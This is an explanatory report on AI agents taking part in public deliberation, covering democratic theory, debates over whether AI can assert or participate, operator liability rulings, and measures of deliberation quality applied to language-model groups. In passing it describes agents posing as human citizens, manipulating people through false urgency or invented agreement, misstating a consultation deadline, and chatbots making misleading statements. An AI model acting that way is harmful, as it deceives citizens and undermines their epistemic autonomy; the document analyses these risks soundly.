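# AI Agents in Public Deliberation: Judging Their Reasoning, Aims and Influence on Opinion

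## Background: public deliberation, AI agents and kinds of influence

Public deliberation is discussion in which people exchange reasons on a shared question and may change their views because of them. For example, a county might ask thirty residents what to do about homeless teenagers, or neighbours might argue about a bypass in the comments under a news story. In the 2020s, AI agents began to take part. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal over many steps and can post, message or vote without a person directing each step. Agents now argue in comment threads, canvass voters and speak on people's behalf, so anyone who hosts, studies or reads a debate may have to judge one.

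### Why democracies value deliberation

*Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) describes deliberation as ranging from a citizens' assembly to a pub conversation the night before an election. In a citizens' assembly, a public authority selects people by lot so that together they resemble the population, gives them evidence and time, and asks for recommendations. In 2024, the organisers of an assembly in Deschutes County, Oregon, wrote to 12,500 residents and selected 30. The panel produced 23 recommendations on youth homelessness over two weekends, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026), a report by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018 considered questions including abortion and climate change, and the OECD's *Deliberative Democracy Toolbox*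 credits the country's assemblies with leading to referendums, constitutional changes or new laws.

The OECD's *Citizen participation and deliberation* counts 716 such processes in 28 countries between 1979 and 2023, with more than 80,000 randomly selected citizens in total. The format is still popular, with 58 assemblies launched or completed in Germany alone in 2025, according to *2025 review* (2026). Far more people argue about politics online, where participants are not randomly selected, there is often no facilitator, and a person or a piece of software needs only an account to join.

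Deliberation is only part of democracy. Parties also bargain, movements organise, and people vote without having talked to the other side. Democratic theorists value deliberation because they think it improves decisions and gives them more authority.

The argument about quality is that discussion pools knowledge scattered among many people. Landemore (2012), in *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters*, holds that a large, inclusive group should usually decide better than a small, able one, because more people tend to bring more cognitive diversity, meaning different ways of representing a problem, categorizing its parts, generating solutions and inferring causes. She builds on mathematical work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, and illustrates it with the film *Twelve Angry Men*. Eleven jurors start out convinced that the defendant is guilty. The twelfth has only a vague doubt,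 which he could not have turned into a case by himself. Once he makes the others give their reasons, they test the evidence from several angles and together reach an acquittal they can defend.

Voting offers no such chance to weed out a bad argument. There, diversity helps because errors cancel. Suppose 60 people will use a new bus each morning, and two residents try to predict the number. One guesses 40, the other 70. Their average, 55, has a squared error of 25, while their individual squared errors are 400 and 100, or 250 on average. The difference, 225, is exactly the variance of the two guesses. Page's result in its simplest form is:

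*squared error of the average guess = average squared error of the guessers − variance of their guesses*

A group therefore improves if its members become more accurate or if they differ more at the same accuracy. When both residents guess 40, the variance is zero and the pair is as wrong as either of them alone, and a thousand more guesses of 40 would not change the error.

Landemore concedes that democracies have a corresponding weakness, because majority rule amplifies any prejudice that citizens share. She thinks the worst case is implausible in a liberal society that encourages dissent. It looks more plausible with AI agents, since one operator can run thousands of accounts on a single model, adding many voices but few perspectives. *Democracy isn't that smart* (2017) criticizes her case more broadly for relying heavily on Hong and Page's studies and extrapolating from them to democracy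 as a whole. The bus example also assumes that there is a right answer. Residents who disagree about whether quiet matters more than jobs may still disagree however well they pool what they know.

The argument about authority comes from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Under his principle of democracy, a law is legitimate only if all citizens can agree to it through a lawmaking process that is itself lawful and based on discussion. The people who must obey the law can then see themselves as its authors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* explains how this could work in a large state, where hardly anyone drafts a statute. Opinion forms in an informal public sphere of unregulated talk, which Habermas called "wild". It then reaches the formal sphere of parliaments and courts, where legislators turn it into law, and citizens accept the result because of the reasons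 behind it.

Citizens therefore author the law indirectly, and only if the opinion that reaches parliament is really the public's. Habermas had worried about this since 1962, when he described a modern public sphere that states, corporations and interest groups could easily manipulate through public relations. Other theorists doubt his account of how public opinion becomes law. William Scheuerman objects that Habermas never shows which institutions turn public opinion into administrative power, and followers of William Riker deny that there is any common good for the law to express.

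The two arguments can lead to different conclusions about an AI agent. An agent that posts a correct but overlooked fact about flood risk adds to the pool of knowledge, just as a person would. But if the same agent states its support for the flood plan, the plan gains no legitimacy on Habermas's account, because legitimacy depends on the assent of citizens.

### What makes a system an agent

A language model is a neural network that developers train first to predict the next fragment of text, then to follow instructions and hold a conversation. By itself, the model only takes in text and produces text, and it keeps no memory of the exchange. To build an agent, developers connect the model to software that gives it information (such as new forum posts), lets it act (for example, by running a search or sending a message) and records what it has done. The agent then repeatedly reads the situation,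 chooses a step, takes it and reads the result.

A chatbot that only answers questions will explain a zoning plan when asked, then stop. An agent told to win support for the plan might look for local forums, start by posting a question in one of them, read the objections and write to the objectors the next morning. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* draws much the same line between chatbots and agents. It reserves the phrase "agentic AI" for larger systems, in which several coordinated agents split up a complex task and work on it for long periods with minimal supervision.

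An agent's operator is the person or organisation that sets it up and writes its standing instructions. The operator may have chosen the agent's side in advance even if the agent writes every sentence it posts, so fluent, responsive posts are no evidence of who chose the goal.

### From scripted bots to conversational models

Automated accounts were used in politics well before capable language models existed. *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (2018) traces one of their first political uses to a 2010 special election in Massachusetts, when a small network of accounts ran a smear campaign against a candidate on Twitter. Such accounts were typically used to boost a person or an idea with likes and follows, according to *Social Bots* (2017). The same paper cites an estimate that bots wrote nearly 19 percent of election-related tweets around the 2016 US presidential vote, and *A new sociology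 of humans and machines* (2024) estimates that 9 to 15 percent of Twitter users were bots. Both estimates predate the platform's change of name and owner. By 2019, ready-made tools let people without coding skills set up simple bots, as *Bots, elections, and social media* (2019) reported. These accounts mostly could not argue. They posted more than people did and replied less, and *Sleeper Social Bots* (2024) notes that a quick look through an account's posts was often enough to expose the simpler ones.

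IBM began Project Debater in 2012 to build a system that could argue. *An autonomous debating system* (Slonim, Bilu and colleagues, 2021) describes it in full. In its public debut in February 2019, it faced Harish Natarajan, a champion debater, in a debate on whether to subsidise preschool. Each side had 15 minutes to prepare, then gave two speeches of up to four minutes each and a two-minute closing statement. The audience voted before and after the debate, and the side that gained more votes won.

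The system had several separate parts. One searched about 400 million newspaper articles for claims and evidence and sorted them by which side they supported. Another stored general arguments that people had written or edited and that could be reused across many topics, such as the argument that bans create black markets. A third listed claims the opponent might make, checked the transcript of the opponent's speech for them and retrieved matching replies. The last part removed repetition, grouped the remaining material by theme and fitted it to a template.

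Slonim and colleagues tested Project Debater on 78 motions. Raters who did not know where the opening speeches came from scored Project Debater's higher than those of every other automatic system, including one built on GPT-2, an early language model, but significantly lower than those of human experts. In a second test, raters read two of its speeches with a human opponent's speech between them. Their average score for a "decent performance" was at least 4 out of 5 on 50 of the 78 motions, though this test did not include a human debater in the system's place for comparison. The system also made some odd mistakes, such as bringing up livestock on a motion to increase the use of artificial insemination. In Scientific American's *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too*, Slonim called the system's results "somewhat inferior on average" to those of expert debaters.

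GPT-4, which OpenAI launched in early 2023, was a single general-purpose model that could argue either side of most motions and answer objections as they came. Not long before, the IBM team had thought it implausible that a single neural model could handle a whole debate. Researchers now directly compare the persuasiveness of conversational models and humans. An operator who uses such a model to run a social media account can have it argue with people who reply, which the bots of the 2010s never did.

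### Four positions in a debate

An agent can advise one participant in a debate. It explains the consultation document, lists the arguments on each side or finds a weakness in a draft letter, and the person decides what to say in public. Other participants may never know that the person used an agent. But if thousands of people consult the same agent, their opinions may begin to err in the same direction, and Landemore's argument fails when that happens.

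A mediator works for the group, drafting or summarising common ground for people who take part themselves. Most of the experiments that Lazar and Manuali survey use language models in this role, to summarise submissions, aggregate opinions or keep a discussion on topic. *Generative Social Choice*, for example, collected participants' statements and preferences and had GPT-4 write new statements that it predicted would attract more support than the existing ones. Such a mediator has considerable power over the outcome even without taking a side, because it words what people end up agreeing to.

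A delegate agent takes part on behalf of a named person. Lazar and Manuali describe a project that used survey data from Brazil's 2022 election to train models to predict an individual's political preferences, so that a model could stand in for that person in a collective decision. The OECD imagines citizens owning and configuring agents that would voice opinions the citizens had chosen beforehand. It also reports that the use of agents in official participation is so far "very limited". In the 50 cases it analysed, the most common AI tools were used to make sense of submissions, assist participants and translate.

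The last position is speaker in its own name, where the agent offers arguments as its own contribution and represents nobody in the room. Project Debater is the nearest early example. The term describes how the speech is labelled, not where the agent's aim came from. IBM built Project Debater, and somebody else picked the motion. It would take much more evidence to show that an agent had a self-formed aim. This means a goal that no instruction gave the agent and that it keeps or revises for its own reasons.

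In practice the positions are not clearly separate. An adviser whose operator has told it to favour one candidate is partly a campaigner, whatever the user believes. An agent that posts under an invented human name poses as a citizen but is not any citizen's delegate.

### Reasons, manipulation and epistemic autonomy

All four positions give an agent epistemic influence, meaning any effect on what people believe, which reasons they weigh or whom they trust. Much of this influence is harmless or welcome, such as the effect of a good translation on people who could not read the original. An agent can also influence people without appearing to argue. For example, a mediator that leaves one objection out of a summary changes which reasons the group will weigh.

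Persuasion by reasons gives people considerations they can examine and reject, and when it succeeds, it does so because they find those considerations good. Manipulation bypasses that assessment or exploits its weak points, for example through false urgency, flattery or invented neighbours who all agree. Whether a claim is true does not settle which kind of influence is at work, since someone who sincerely offers a mistaken argument is still persuading by reasons, while someone can manipulate people with an accurate crime statistic by choosing it to frighten them and leaving out its context. An appeal to emotion is not necessarily manipulative either, since fear of a flood may be an apt response to the evidence. Long conversations make the distinction harder to enforce, because an agent with a memory can learn what a particular person fears and whose approval she wants.

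Manipulation damages epistemic autonomy, a person's ability to form and revise beliefs by assessing reasons for themselves. Philosophers disagree about how much independence this requires, but few would say that trusting a competent doctor forfeits it. Both arguments for deliberation rely on epistemic autonomy. If one campaign has steered people to the same belief, they add little diversity to the pool of views, and assent obtained by trickery is a poor basis for saying that citizens make their own laws.

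A forum host or public body facing an AI agent must make several judgements, and the later ones depend on the earlier. The first are whether the agent can count as a participant at all, whether what it does amounts to deliberation, and whose aims it pursues. The next concern its effects: how well it persuades compared with people, how much of that influence reaches ordinary life, and whether it is concealing what it is or faking agreement. The host or body can then choose a role for the agent, ask whether its influence respects people's epistemic autonomy, and work out how the public can stay in control of AI voices.

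## Deciding what an AI agent would need to count as a participant

An AI agent with a forum account can post, reply and sometimes vote, so in a minimal sense it already takes part. People who doubt that it is a participant use the word in a stricter sense, for someone whom others can question, who owes them an answer, and who may reconsider after hearing theirs. Habermas described these expectations in his theory of communicative action, which philosophers have since used to assess language models.

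### The three claims in a political post

Habermas distinguishes communicative action from strategic action. People act communicatively when they talk to understand one another and coordinate their actions on that basis. They act strategically when they fix a goal in advance and choose whatever means will reach it. A resident who explains to her neighbours why she wants a bypass, and would drop the idea if they showed her it was a bad one, acts communicatively. If she says whatever will get them to sign her petition, she acts strategically.

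According to Habermas, a speaker who seeks understanding claims at once that what she says is true, that it is right by norms her listeners could accept, and that she means it. Listeners can challenge each claim, and she should then be able to support it. Liars depend on these expectations too, as Monti (2026) points out in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, because a lie would fool nobody if listeners did not expect sincerity.

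Suppose an agent posts this in a town's forum: "The council's own study says the bypass would take 900 lorries a day off Mill Street. The town owes the families there some relief. I worry about the children who walk to school along it."

Anyone can check the figure of 900 against the study, and if the agent misread it, the agent can post a correction. It is harder for the agent to respond if a neighbour replies that the council miscounted. She could count the lorries on Mill Street herself. Monti argues that a language model has no such access to the world, so its claims to truth derive from texts that people wrote. This is less clearly true of agents than of the chatbots he discusses, because a developer could connect an agent to the council's traffic sensors. The agent would then be about as well placed as a resident who relies on official data, as most people do for lorry numbers.

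The sentence about what the town owes is a claim to rightness. If someone objects that the families knowingly bought cheap houses on a main road, the agent can probably give a decent reply. But Habermas holds that a norm is valid only if everyone could approve it as a participant in a discussion about what to do. Such judgements rest on the relations of people who share a world, and the agent pays no council tax and will never hear the lorries. A resident who runs the agent could take over the claim and defend it as her own, whereas a campaign firm in another country could defend the argument but not speak as a neighbour.

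Nobody can verify an agent's claim to be worried. People normally judge sincerity by comparing what someone says she feels with what she does. Monti (2024) objected in *AI Enters Public Discourse* that language models produce only more writing, not actions to compare it with, and have no known inner states. Agents do act, and their software keeps records, so a host might discover that the same agent had opposed the bypass in another thread. This would be good evidence against the claim, but no record could confirm that the agent worries. If the operator worries about the children, the honest course is to say so in the operator's name.

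### Monti's argument against full participation

Monti does not think that language models are mere instruments. His 2024 paper calls them authors, because they write original contributions that can explain a difficult idea or bring up one that everybody had overlooked. He denies that they are "communicative agents", and his argument has four steps:

1. A communicative agent raises claims and defends them from her own relations to the natural world, to other people and to her inner life.
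2. A language model generates text from statistical patterns in what people have written, and has none of these relations. Its competence in making claims is therefore "structurally derivative" of theirs.
3. A communicative agent can also reconsider the rules she follows in the light of what others say. Developers set a model's rules from outside. If they ban a word, the chatbot cannot contest the ban and revise it.
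4. A language model therefore contributes to discussion without being a communicative agent, and responsibility for what it contributes falls on humans.

Tools and sensors weaken the second step. A press officer is an awkward human parallel for the third, because she cannot revise her employer's line either and may have to avoid certain words. But she can come to think the line is wrong and resign. Monti's objection applies to an agent only if nothing it hears in the discussion could lead it to abandon the side its operator chose, and a host cannot tell whether this is so from the quality of the agent's replies.

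In his 2026 paper, Monti calls chatbots "linguistic machines", speakers whose performance is separated from agency. He also considers whether it would help if a chatbot showed which of its training sources bear on a statement and how, instead of generating more text that looks like an explanation. He thinks this would bring the exchange closer to a reasoned dialogue but would not make it reciprocal, because a user may be convinced of something while the chatbot can only produce statements of conviction.

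### Whether an agent can assert anything

Another approach starts from speech acts, the things people do by speaking, such as promising, ordering or asserting. To assert something is to put it forward as true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on assertion separates the surface properties by which listeners recognise an assertion, such as the indicative mood, from the deeper properties that make it one. The agent's sentence about 900 lorries has the surface properties, but philosophers disagree about the deeper ones.

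According to one argument, which draws on Kant, a language model cannot assert anything. Asserting is an action, an action requires an intention, and an intention requires a goal that belongs to whoever is acting. Kant contrasted organisms, which maintain themselves, with mechanisms such as watches, which serve purposes that somebody else gave them. On this argument, a language model is a mechanism, because developers chose what it would learn to do and users decide what to do with it. It therefore has no goals of its own and cannot form the intentions that asserting requires.

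Suppose the agent tells residents that the consultation closes on Friday when it closes on Wednesday. If a human canvasser had said this, people would wonder whether she had made a mistake or wanted to keep them from responding. A defender of the Kantian argument would say that either the agent malfunctioned or somebody else set it up to mislead. The agent itself could have meant to mislead residents only if it had an aim it had formed itself. Whether any agent has such an aim is an empirical question, and if one did, the argument would lose its central premise.

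Several philosophers think the Kantian argument requires too much. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), sort theories of assertion by whether they define it through its norms, its effects, its causes or the commitments that come with it. The Kantian argument considers only causes. Cappelen and Dever expect that philosophers who set aside merely human features will find some notion of assertion that fits machines. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, are unconvinced, because Cappelen and Dever do not develop such a theory or show that it would be better than the existing ones. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) argues that even if machines cannot intend anything and we call their output "quasi-assertion", it does not follow that quasi-assertion is an inhuman form of communication.

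Williams and Bayne propose a middle category, which they call proto-assertion. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about her day is not clearly asserting that she went to the zoo, but she is on the way to doing so. They think chatbots do something comparable, though with a different mix of abilities. Part of their evidence comes from studies of the models' internal activity. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found patterns of activity in two Llama models that tracked whether a statement was true. When they shifted the activity along those patterns, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. Other researchers found internal states that can start or interrupt a task such as translation, a little as an intention would. Williams and Bayne take such findings to show that chatbots have states resembling beliefs and intentions in some respects, but doubt that they have either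 in full.

*AI assertion* (Butlin and Viebahn, 2025) ties assertion to accountability and sets two requirements. An asserter's output must have the function of describing things, which Butlin and Viebahn think some models trained for correctness may satisfy. The people it deals with must also be able to sanction it, and they think current models fail this requirement. As Williams and Bayne explain the idea, sanctioning requires that others keep track of a speaker's credibility, that the speaker is sensitive to this, and that losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings, which cleans and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. It responds to criticism, but nobody would say the complaints punished it.

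The requirement about social practice thus becomes one about inner states, because Butlin and Viebahn suspect that nothing can be bad for a system unless it is conscious or cares about something. Williams and Bayne read the same mixed result as a sign of proto-assertion. An agent in a forum looks much like the thermometer. A host can ban it for repeated falsehoods, but as far as anyone can tell, only the operator loses anything.

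### Agency by degrees and the value of a reason

The arguments so far mostly measure an agent against an adult human. Symons and Abumusab (2024) reject that approach in *Social Agency for Artifacts*. They describe a gulf between computer scientists, some of whom count worms, thermostats and countries as agents, and philosophers who require beliefs, desires and intentions. They think agency varies in both degree and kind. A self-driving car may have a lot of agency on a motorway, less in a crowded city centre, and hardly any when dealing with other people. For instance, it may lack information about how far people in Lisbon would drive onto the pavement to let an ambulance past.

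Symons and Abumusab borrow three conditions for minimal agency from research on simple organisms. A system must be distinguishable from its surroundings, generate activity, as a gliding bird does when it adjusts its flight but a drifting cloud does not, and regulate what it does by some norm. They think chatbots meet all three at the level of conversation, because a chatbot is a distinct party to the exchange and shapes its replies by built-in rules and social expectations. They leave moral agency aside, so their argument gives a host good reason to examine how an agent affects a discussion, but no reason to grant it a vote.

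van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, agree that human agency is the wrong yardstick, since a test that demands beliefs and desires would also exclude most animals. They still want a threshold, because people treat agents differently from things with a few agent-like qualities. On their model, things are "up to" an agent. What it does depends on its environment, on the range of things it can do, and on what it has itself learned and achieved over time, and its actions change all of these in turn. A cat that has taken to pushing mugs off tables qualifies. The language models they assessed did not, though they thought that adding memory and tools might be a way forward. Many current agents have both. An agent that changes its approach to the bypass after a month of objections comes closer to their model than a chatbot that forgets each conversation,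 but it may still be pursuing a goal that was never up to it.

Another approach is to judge what the agent contributed, whatever its status. An overlooked fact about flood risk helps the town no matter who points it out. Landemore's case for pooling knowledge implies this, and Monti agrees on this point. The approach works best for reasons that others can check, and badly when they have to take the agent's word, for example that it has talked to forty shopkeepers and most are in favour. It also doesn't cover expressions of support, which count only when they come from citizens.

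### What an answerable operator would settle

Having an identifiable operator who answers for an agent does not change the agent itself. It therefore does not answer the Kantian argument, whose premises concern goals and intentions. It also does not answer Monti's points about experience and self-reflection, or help the agent meet Butlin and Viebahn's requirement that losing credibility be bad for the speaker. But an operator can reply when somebody challenges a post and bear the consequences when the reply is poor, so objections that rest only on the lack of anyone to hold to account would lose most of their force.

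In two cases, German courts have held operators responsible for their AI systems' statements, rejecting some of the excuses an operator might try. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm held a medical practice liable for misleading statements by the chatbot on its website, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). The court did not accept that the chatbot was a third party, and a Canadian decision in 2024 reached the same conclusion. Schneier and Sanders (2026) report in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* that another German court found Google liable for its AI search summaries in June 2026. That court rejected the defence that users can check for themselves and treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business. Neither German case concerned an agent that argues about politics.

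Philosophers model this as proxy assertion. In an example by Philip Nickel, a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour is responsible for what she says in the shop. Williams and Bayne object that in an ordinary conversation with a general-purpose chatbot, nobody in particular is speaking through the machine. A campaign's agent is an easier case, because the campaign set it up to argue for the bypass and can endorse its posts in advance. Williams and Bayne add, following Butlin and Viebahn, that a proxy with real freedom to interpret its brief would need the mental capacities in dispute. That is a serious problem for a theory of assertion but a much smaller one for a host, who needs someone to be accountable for the claim and can leave open who, strictly speaking, made it.

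Löhr raises a harder objection in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*. Speech acts create obligations to particular people. If I tell you that the bank opens on Sundays, I am responsible to you for that being true, and if I promise to mow your lawn, you can hold me to it in a way that a passer-by cannot. Suppose the agent promises a resident that it will put her objection to the council. The operator may never have heard of her. Löhr argues that naming an owner does not solve this problem, because we cannot make sense of the conversation without attributing the promise to the chatbot itself. He concludes that either chatbots do not really speak or we must broaden our idea of responsibility, and he prefers the second option. An operator could partly remedy the problem by undertaking to honour the agent's promises, as companies do when their staff make promises without consulting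 them. The resident's objection would then reach the council, even though no person had promised her that it would.

Operators may also object that they didn't choose the agent's words. HIIG's *The AI agent that bit back* discusses the Shambaugh case, in which no human had decided what an agent would say. It suggests that in such cases it may be more fitting to hold people responsible for creating or running a system that can produce harmful statements than for a particular statement. Monti spreads responsibility more widely, among owners, developers, users and people who share the text. A host may require one named operator to answer for an agent as a practical rule, and still find that a developer deserves part of the blame.

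Having an answerable operator would do little about the experience of citizenship, which concerns the political theorist Lowry Pressly. In *Talk to a Human . . . Speak to a Human*, he writes that research on AI and democracy has concentrated on deliberation, knowledge, representation and policymaking. He asks what people may lose or gain when machines become their partners in democratic deliberation, and draws attention to civic education. On a town forum, a resident might spend an evening answering an agent's points about the bypass and feel afterwards that she had not talked to a fellow citizen, even if both sides used excellent sources and the agent's operator was on call. Another resident might be glad to rehearse her case with an opponent who never loses patience. Pressly's question is partly about what deliberation does for the people in it, so it can't be answered by a theory of assertion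 or a liability rule.

### Tools and epistemic agents

These disputes are sharpest over the distinction between a tool and an epistemic agent. A tool supplies information that people rely on as far as its record warrants, while an epistemic agent forms and revises beliefs for reasons, and others can ask it to account for them. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil distinguish the two by people's attitudes, saying that people rely on machines without trusting them because nobody expects a machine to grasp why an act is wrong or to care about its user. Someone whose thermometer misreads will recalibrate it, but people misled by a neighbour in the forum want to know why she said what she did, and they may resent it.

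An AI agent fits neither category neatly. Unlike a thermometer, it can give reasons for the figure of 900 lorries and withdraw the figure when challenged. But the withdrawal alone does not show that the agent has changed its mind, or even that it has a mind. A host can reasonably discuss the agent's reasons as it would anyone's, while relying on the agent only as far as others can check it and holding the operator responsible.

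This leaves questions about consciousness and intention open, and a host has no means of settling them anyway. Monti's own conditions are that people disclose which contributions an AI system wrote and who brought them in, and that they stand ready to answer challenges. He thinks disclosure matters even more in formal procedures, where citizens are supposed to be the authors of the law. A host who accepts the reasoning above could check the following before admitting an agent, and again while it posts:

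- Every post carries a label that identifies the author as an AI agent and names its operator.
- A person at the operator replies to a test challenge within a set time, and has the authority to correct or withdraw posts.
- Factual claims come with sources that other participants can open.
- The agent does not claim feelings, a home in the area or personal experience. If the operator has a stake, the operator states it in its own name.
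- The host can see what the agent has posted elsewhere on the forum, and corrections appear where the error did.
- The operator has agreed in writing to honour any promise the agent makes to a participant.
- The forum leaves the agent out of every vote, petition and count of support.

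## Testing whether AI agents deliberate

A host cannot tell from an agent's replies whether other people's reasons have changed its view. If the agent on the town forum supports a shorter bypass after an objection about the school run, the objection may have changed its view, or the agent may have been about to propose a shorter bypass anyway. Political scientists have long had the same problem with people, since a meeting can be polite and well argued without changing how anyone reasons. Researchers now apply the measures that political scientists developed to groups of language models.

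### Scoring the quality of talk

Marco Steenbergen and colleagues published the Discourse Quality Index (DQI) in 2003 to score parliamentary debates. *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (Flechtner, 2025) lists its five dimensions: participation, level of justification, content of justification, respect and constructive politics. A post that said "The bypass is a disgrace" would score badly on most of them. One that gave the number of lorries that would leave Mill Street, appealed to the interests of the whole town, took the objectors seriously and proposed a compromise route would score much better.

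AQuA (2024) automates the scoring. It adds small trained modules to a language model, each of which rates one quality, such as rationality, respect or storytelling. It weights the ratings by how closely each tracks experts' judgements and combines them into a single score.

Language models were already good at some of this in 2024. In *Towards Deliberating Agents*, which used its own variant of such an index, GPT-4o scored 9.41 out of 10 for justified reasoning, but only 3.41 for asking questions and 2.43 for storytelling. People, by contrast, tend to tell stories well and justify their positions poorly.

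A high score for deliberation is not evidence that the agents listened to each other. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) had groups of six agents debate Korean policy questions, and two other models rated the transcripts. The groups in which no agent changed sides scored higher, averaging 1.98 out of 3 for justification and 1.95 out of 2 for respect. In the groups where agents did change sides (47 percent of agents, on average), the scores were 1.94 and 1.25.

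Counting changed minds isn't a reliable test of deliberation either. Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2024) point out in *How Deliberation Happens* that opinions also change for reasons that have little to do with deliberation, for example when a group becomes more polarized.

### Comparing reasons with choices

Simon Niemeyer and Francesco Veri described an alternative in *Deliberative reason index* (2022). The Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) measures how the views in a group fit together, usually before and after a discussion, rather than the discussion itself. It is meant to detect meta-consensus, a shared understanding of how considerations relate to the options. Two residents can share this understanding and still disagree about the bypass. For example, both might accept that someone who cares most about the meadow should oppose the bypass and someone who cares most about Mill Street should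 support it.

One of the forums that Niemeyer and colleagues studied was a citizens' jury on the Bloomfield Track, a road through the Daintree rainforest in Queensland. The jurors rated statements from the public debate, for example that erosion from the track was damaging coral reefs, or that the track gave quick access to remote areas. They also ranked five options, from laying bitumen to closing the road. Surveys of this kind usually have 20 to 40 statements and fewer than ten options. The calculation has four steps:

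1. For each pair of participants, find the correlation between their ratings of the considerations. DRI uses Spearman's correlation (ρ), which compares the order in which two people put things. It is 1 if the orders match, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.
2. Do the same for their rankings of the options.
3. Take the gap between the two correlations, ignoring its sign.
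4. Average the gaps over all pairs, double the result and subtract it from 1.

Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, gives this as a formula:

*DRI = 1 − (2 ÷ number of pairs) × sum over all pairs of |ρ(considerations) − ρ(preferences)|*

Three residents form three pairs. If their gaps are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, the sum is 0.6, two-thirds of that is 0.4, and DRI is 0.6. If all three rank the options identically, every correlation between their preferences is 1. But if their considerations correlate at only 0.4, each gap is 0.6 and DRI is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. They want the same thing for reasons that have little in common, and agreeing on preferences does not in itself raise the index. Two opponents whose considerations correlate at −0.7 and whose preferences correlate at −0.8 have a gap of only 0.1, so their DRI is much higher, at 0.8.

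In the Queensland jury, DRI rose from −0.07 to 0.49. The jurors had agreed on much about the rainforest beforehand, but their preferences did not reflect that agreement. Niemeyer and colleagues blame misleading claims from both environmental and development interests. DRI increased in 16 of the 19 forums they analysed. In Uppsala, a control group that only filled in the survey twice showed no such improvement.

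A score of 0 corresponds to an average gap of 0.5, roughly what random answers produce. Flechtner gives the range as −1 to 1, but the printed formula can go lower. If two people agree completely on the considerations but rank the options in opposite orders, their gap is 2 and their DRI is −3. This rarely matters in practice, because Niemeyer and colleagues treat even a strongly negative group score as hypothetical. Which version of the index a study used matters more. The software package *deliberr* (Kreia Umbelino and Veri, 2026) calculates DRI with either an original or an "adjusted" formula and uses the adjusted one by default, so scores from different studies may not be comparable.

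DRI also depends on which statements the survey includes. Flechtner explains in the 2025 thesis that if the list leaves out a consideration that matters to some participants, their preferences may shift while their recorded considerations stay the same, and the score will change for no visible reason. Another weakness is more serious for machines than for people. Five copies of a model that give identical answers have correlations of 1 throughout and no gaps, so they get a perfect DRI of 1 even if they never communicated.

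### How far apart the participants start

*The Deliberative Deficit* therefore also measures diversity. It treats each participant's standardised survey answers as the coordinates of a point and averages the straight-line distances between all pairs of points. If two participants' answers differ by 3 on one item and 4 on another and match on the rest, they are 5 apart, because √(3² + 4²) = 5. Random selection gives citizens' assemblies some of this diversity, but anyone assembling a group of agents must choose among models trained on much the same text.

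Researchers disagree about how alike these models are. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) examined 100 open-ended requests and found that different models often gave strikingly similar responses, sometimes with long passages in the same words. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues object that comparing these responses with responses to unrelated requests was too easy a test. Any two metaphors about time, for example, will resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe. Schaeffer and colleagues still found some similarity under a stricter comparison, but prompting reliably made the responses more varied.

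Comparing models with people who answered the same request is more informative. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) did this for 23 models in 13 languages and found that most pairs of models gave more similar responses than pairs of people did. The average similarity was 0.857 between two responses from the same model and 0.750 between responses from different models. An organiser who wants variety will therefore get more by switching models than by asking the same model again.

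Agents' answers to political questions can be extremely uniform. Jang and colleagues gave agents 640 fictional Korean identities and the questionnaire from a national survey. Two agents of the same sex, age group, education and region chose an identical pair of options 46 to 47 percent of the time, compared with 4 to 8 percent for two real respondents matched in the same way.

Whether discussion helps a group of AI models can depend on the group's diversity. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, showed photographs of a jar to three small models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and asked how many plastic disks it held. When the models discussed the question and agreed on a number, the average squared error (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.164, compared with 0.195 for the average of their first guesses. Models that saw one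 another's numbers but did not talk improved less. Discussion also helped the models judge which papers a machine-learning conference had accepted and predict results at the 2026 football World Cup. Groups made up of copies of one model did not benefit from discussion.

This is good evidence that agents can gain from talking to each other, and it fits Landemore's argument about cognitive diversity. But many political questions, unlike the number of disks in the jar, have no right answer.

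### Agents on the topics of citizens' assemblies

Flechtner applied all three measures to questions of that kind. The twelve topics came from real assemblies whose members had taken DRI surveys, so the answers of 407 people were available for comparison. In each run, five agents took the same survey twice. In two-thirds of the runs, they held a two-round discussion in between, and each agent received the transcript so far before it spoke. In the other runs, the agents just answered again, which showed how much their answers drifted without discussion.

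The discussions used one of two prompts. The basic prompt told the agents only that they were in a citizens' assembly and should deliberate. The "normative" prompt also asked them to give reasons, engage with other perspectives and avoid premature consensus. The eleven model configurations used GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2, and two of them mixed models from different companies. With three conditions and five repetitions, there were 1,980 runs in total. The human figure for AQuA comes from a different event, a Europe-wide deliberative poll called Europolis.

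| Measure | Groups of agents | Groups of people |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of talk (AQuA, 0 to 4) | 2.94 | 2.98 |
| Gain in DRI (agents: normative prompt) | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Diversity before discussion (agents: normative prompt) | 6.5 | 18.8 |
| Change in diversity (agents: normative prompt) | +0.26 | −1.21 |

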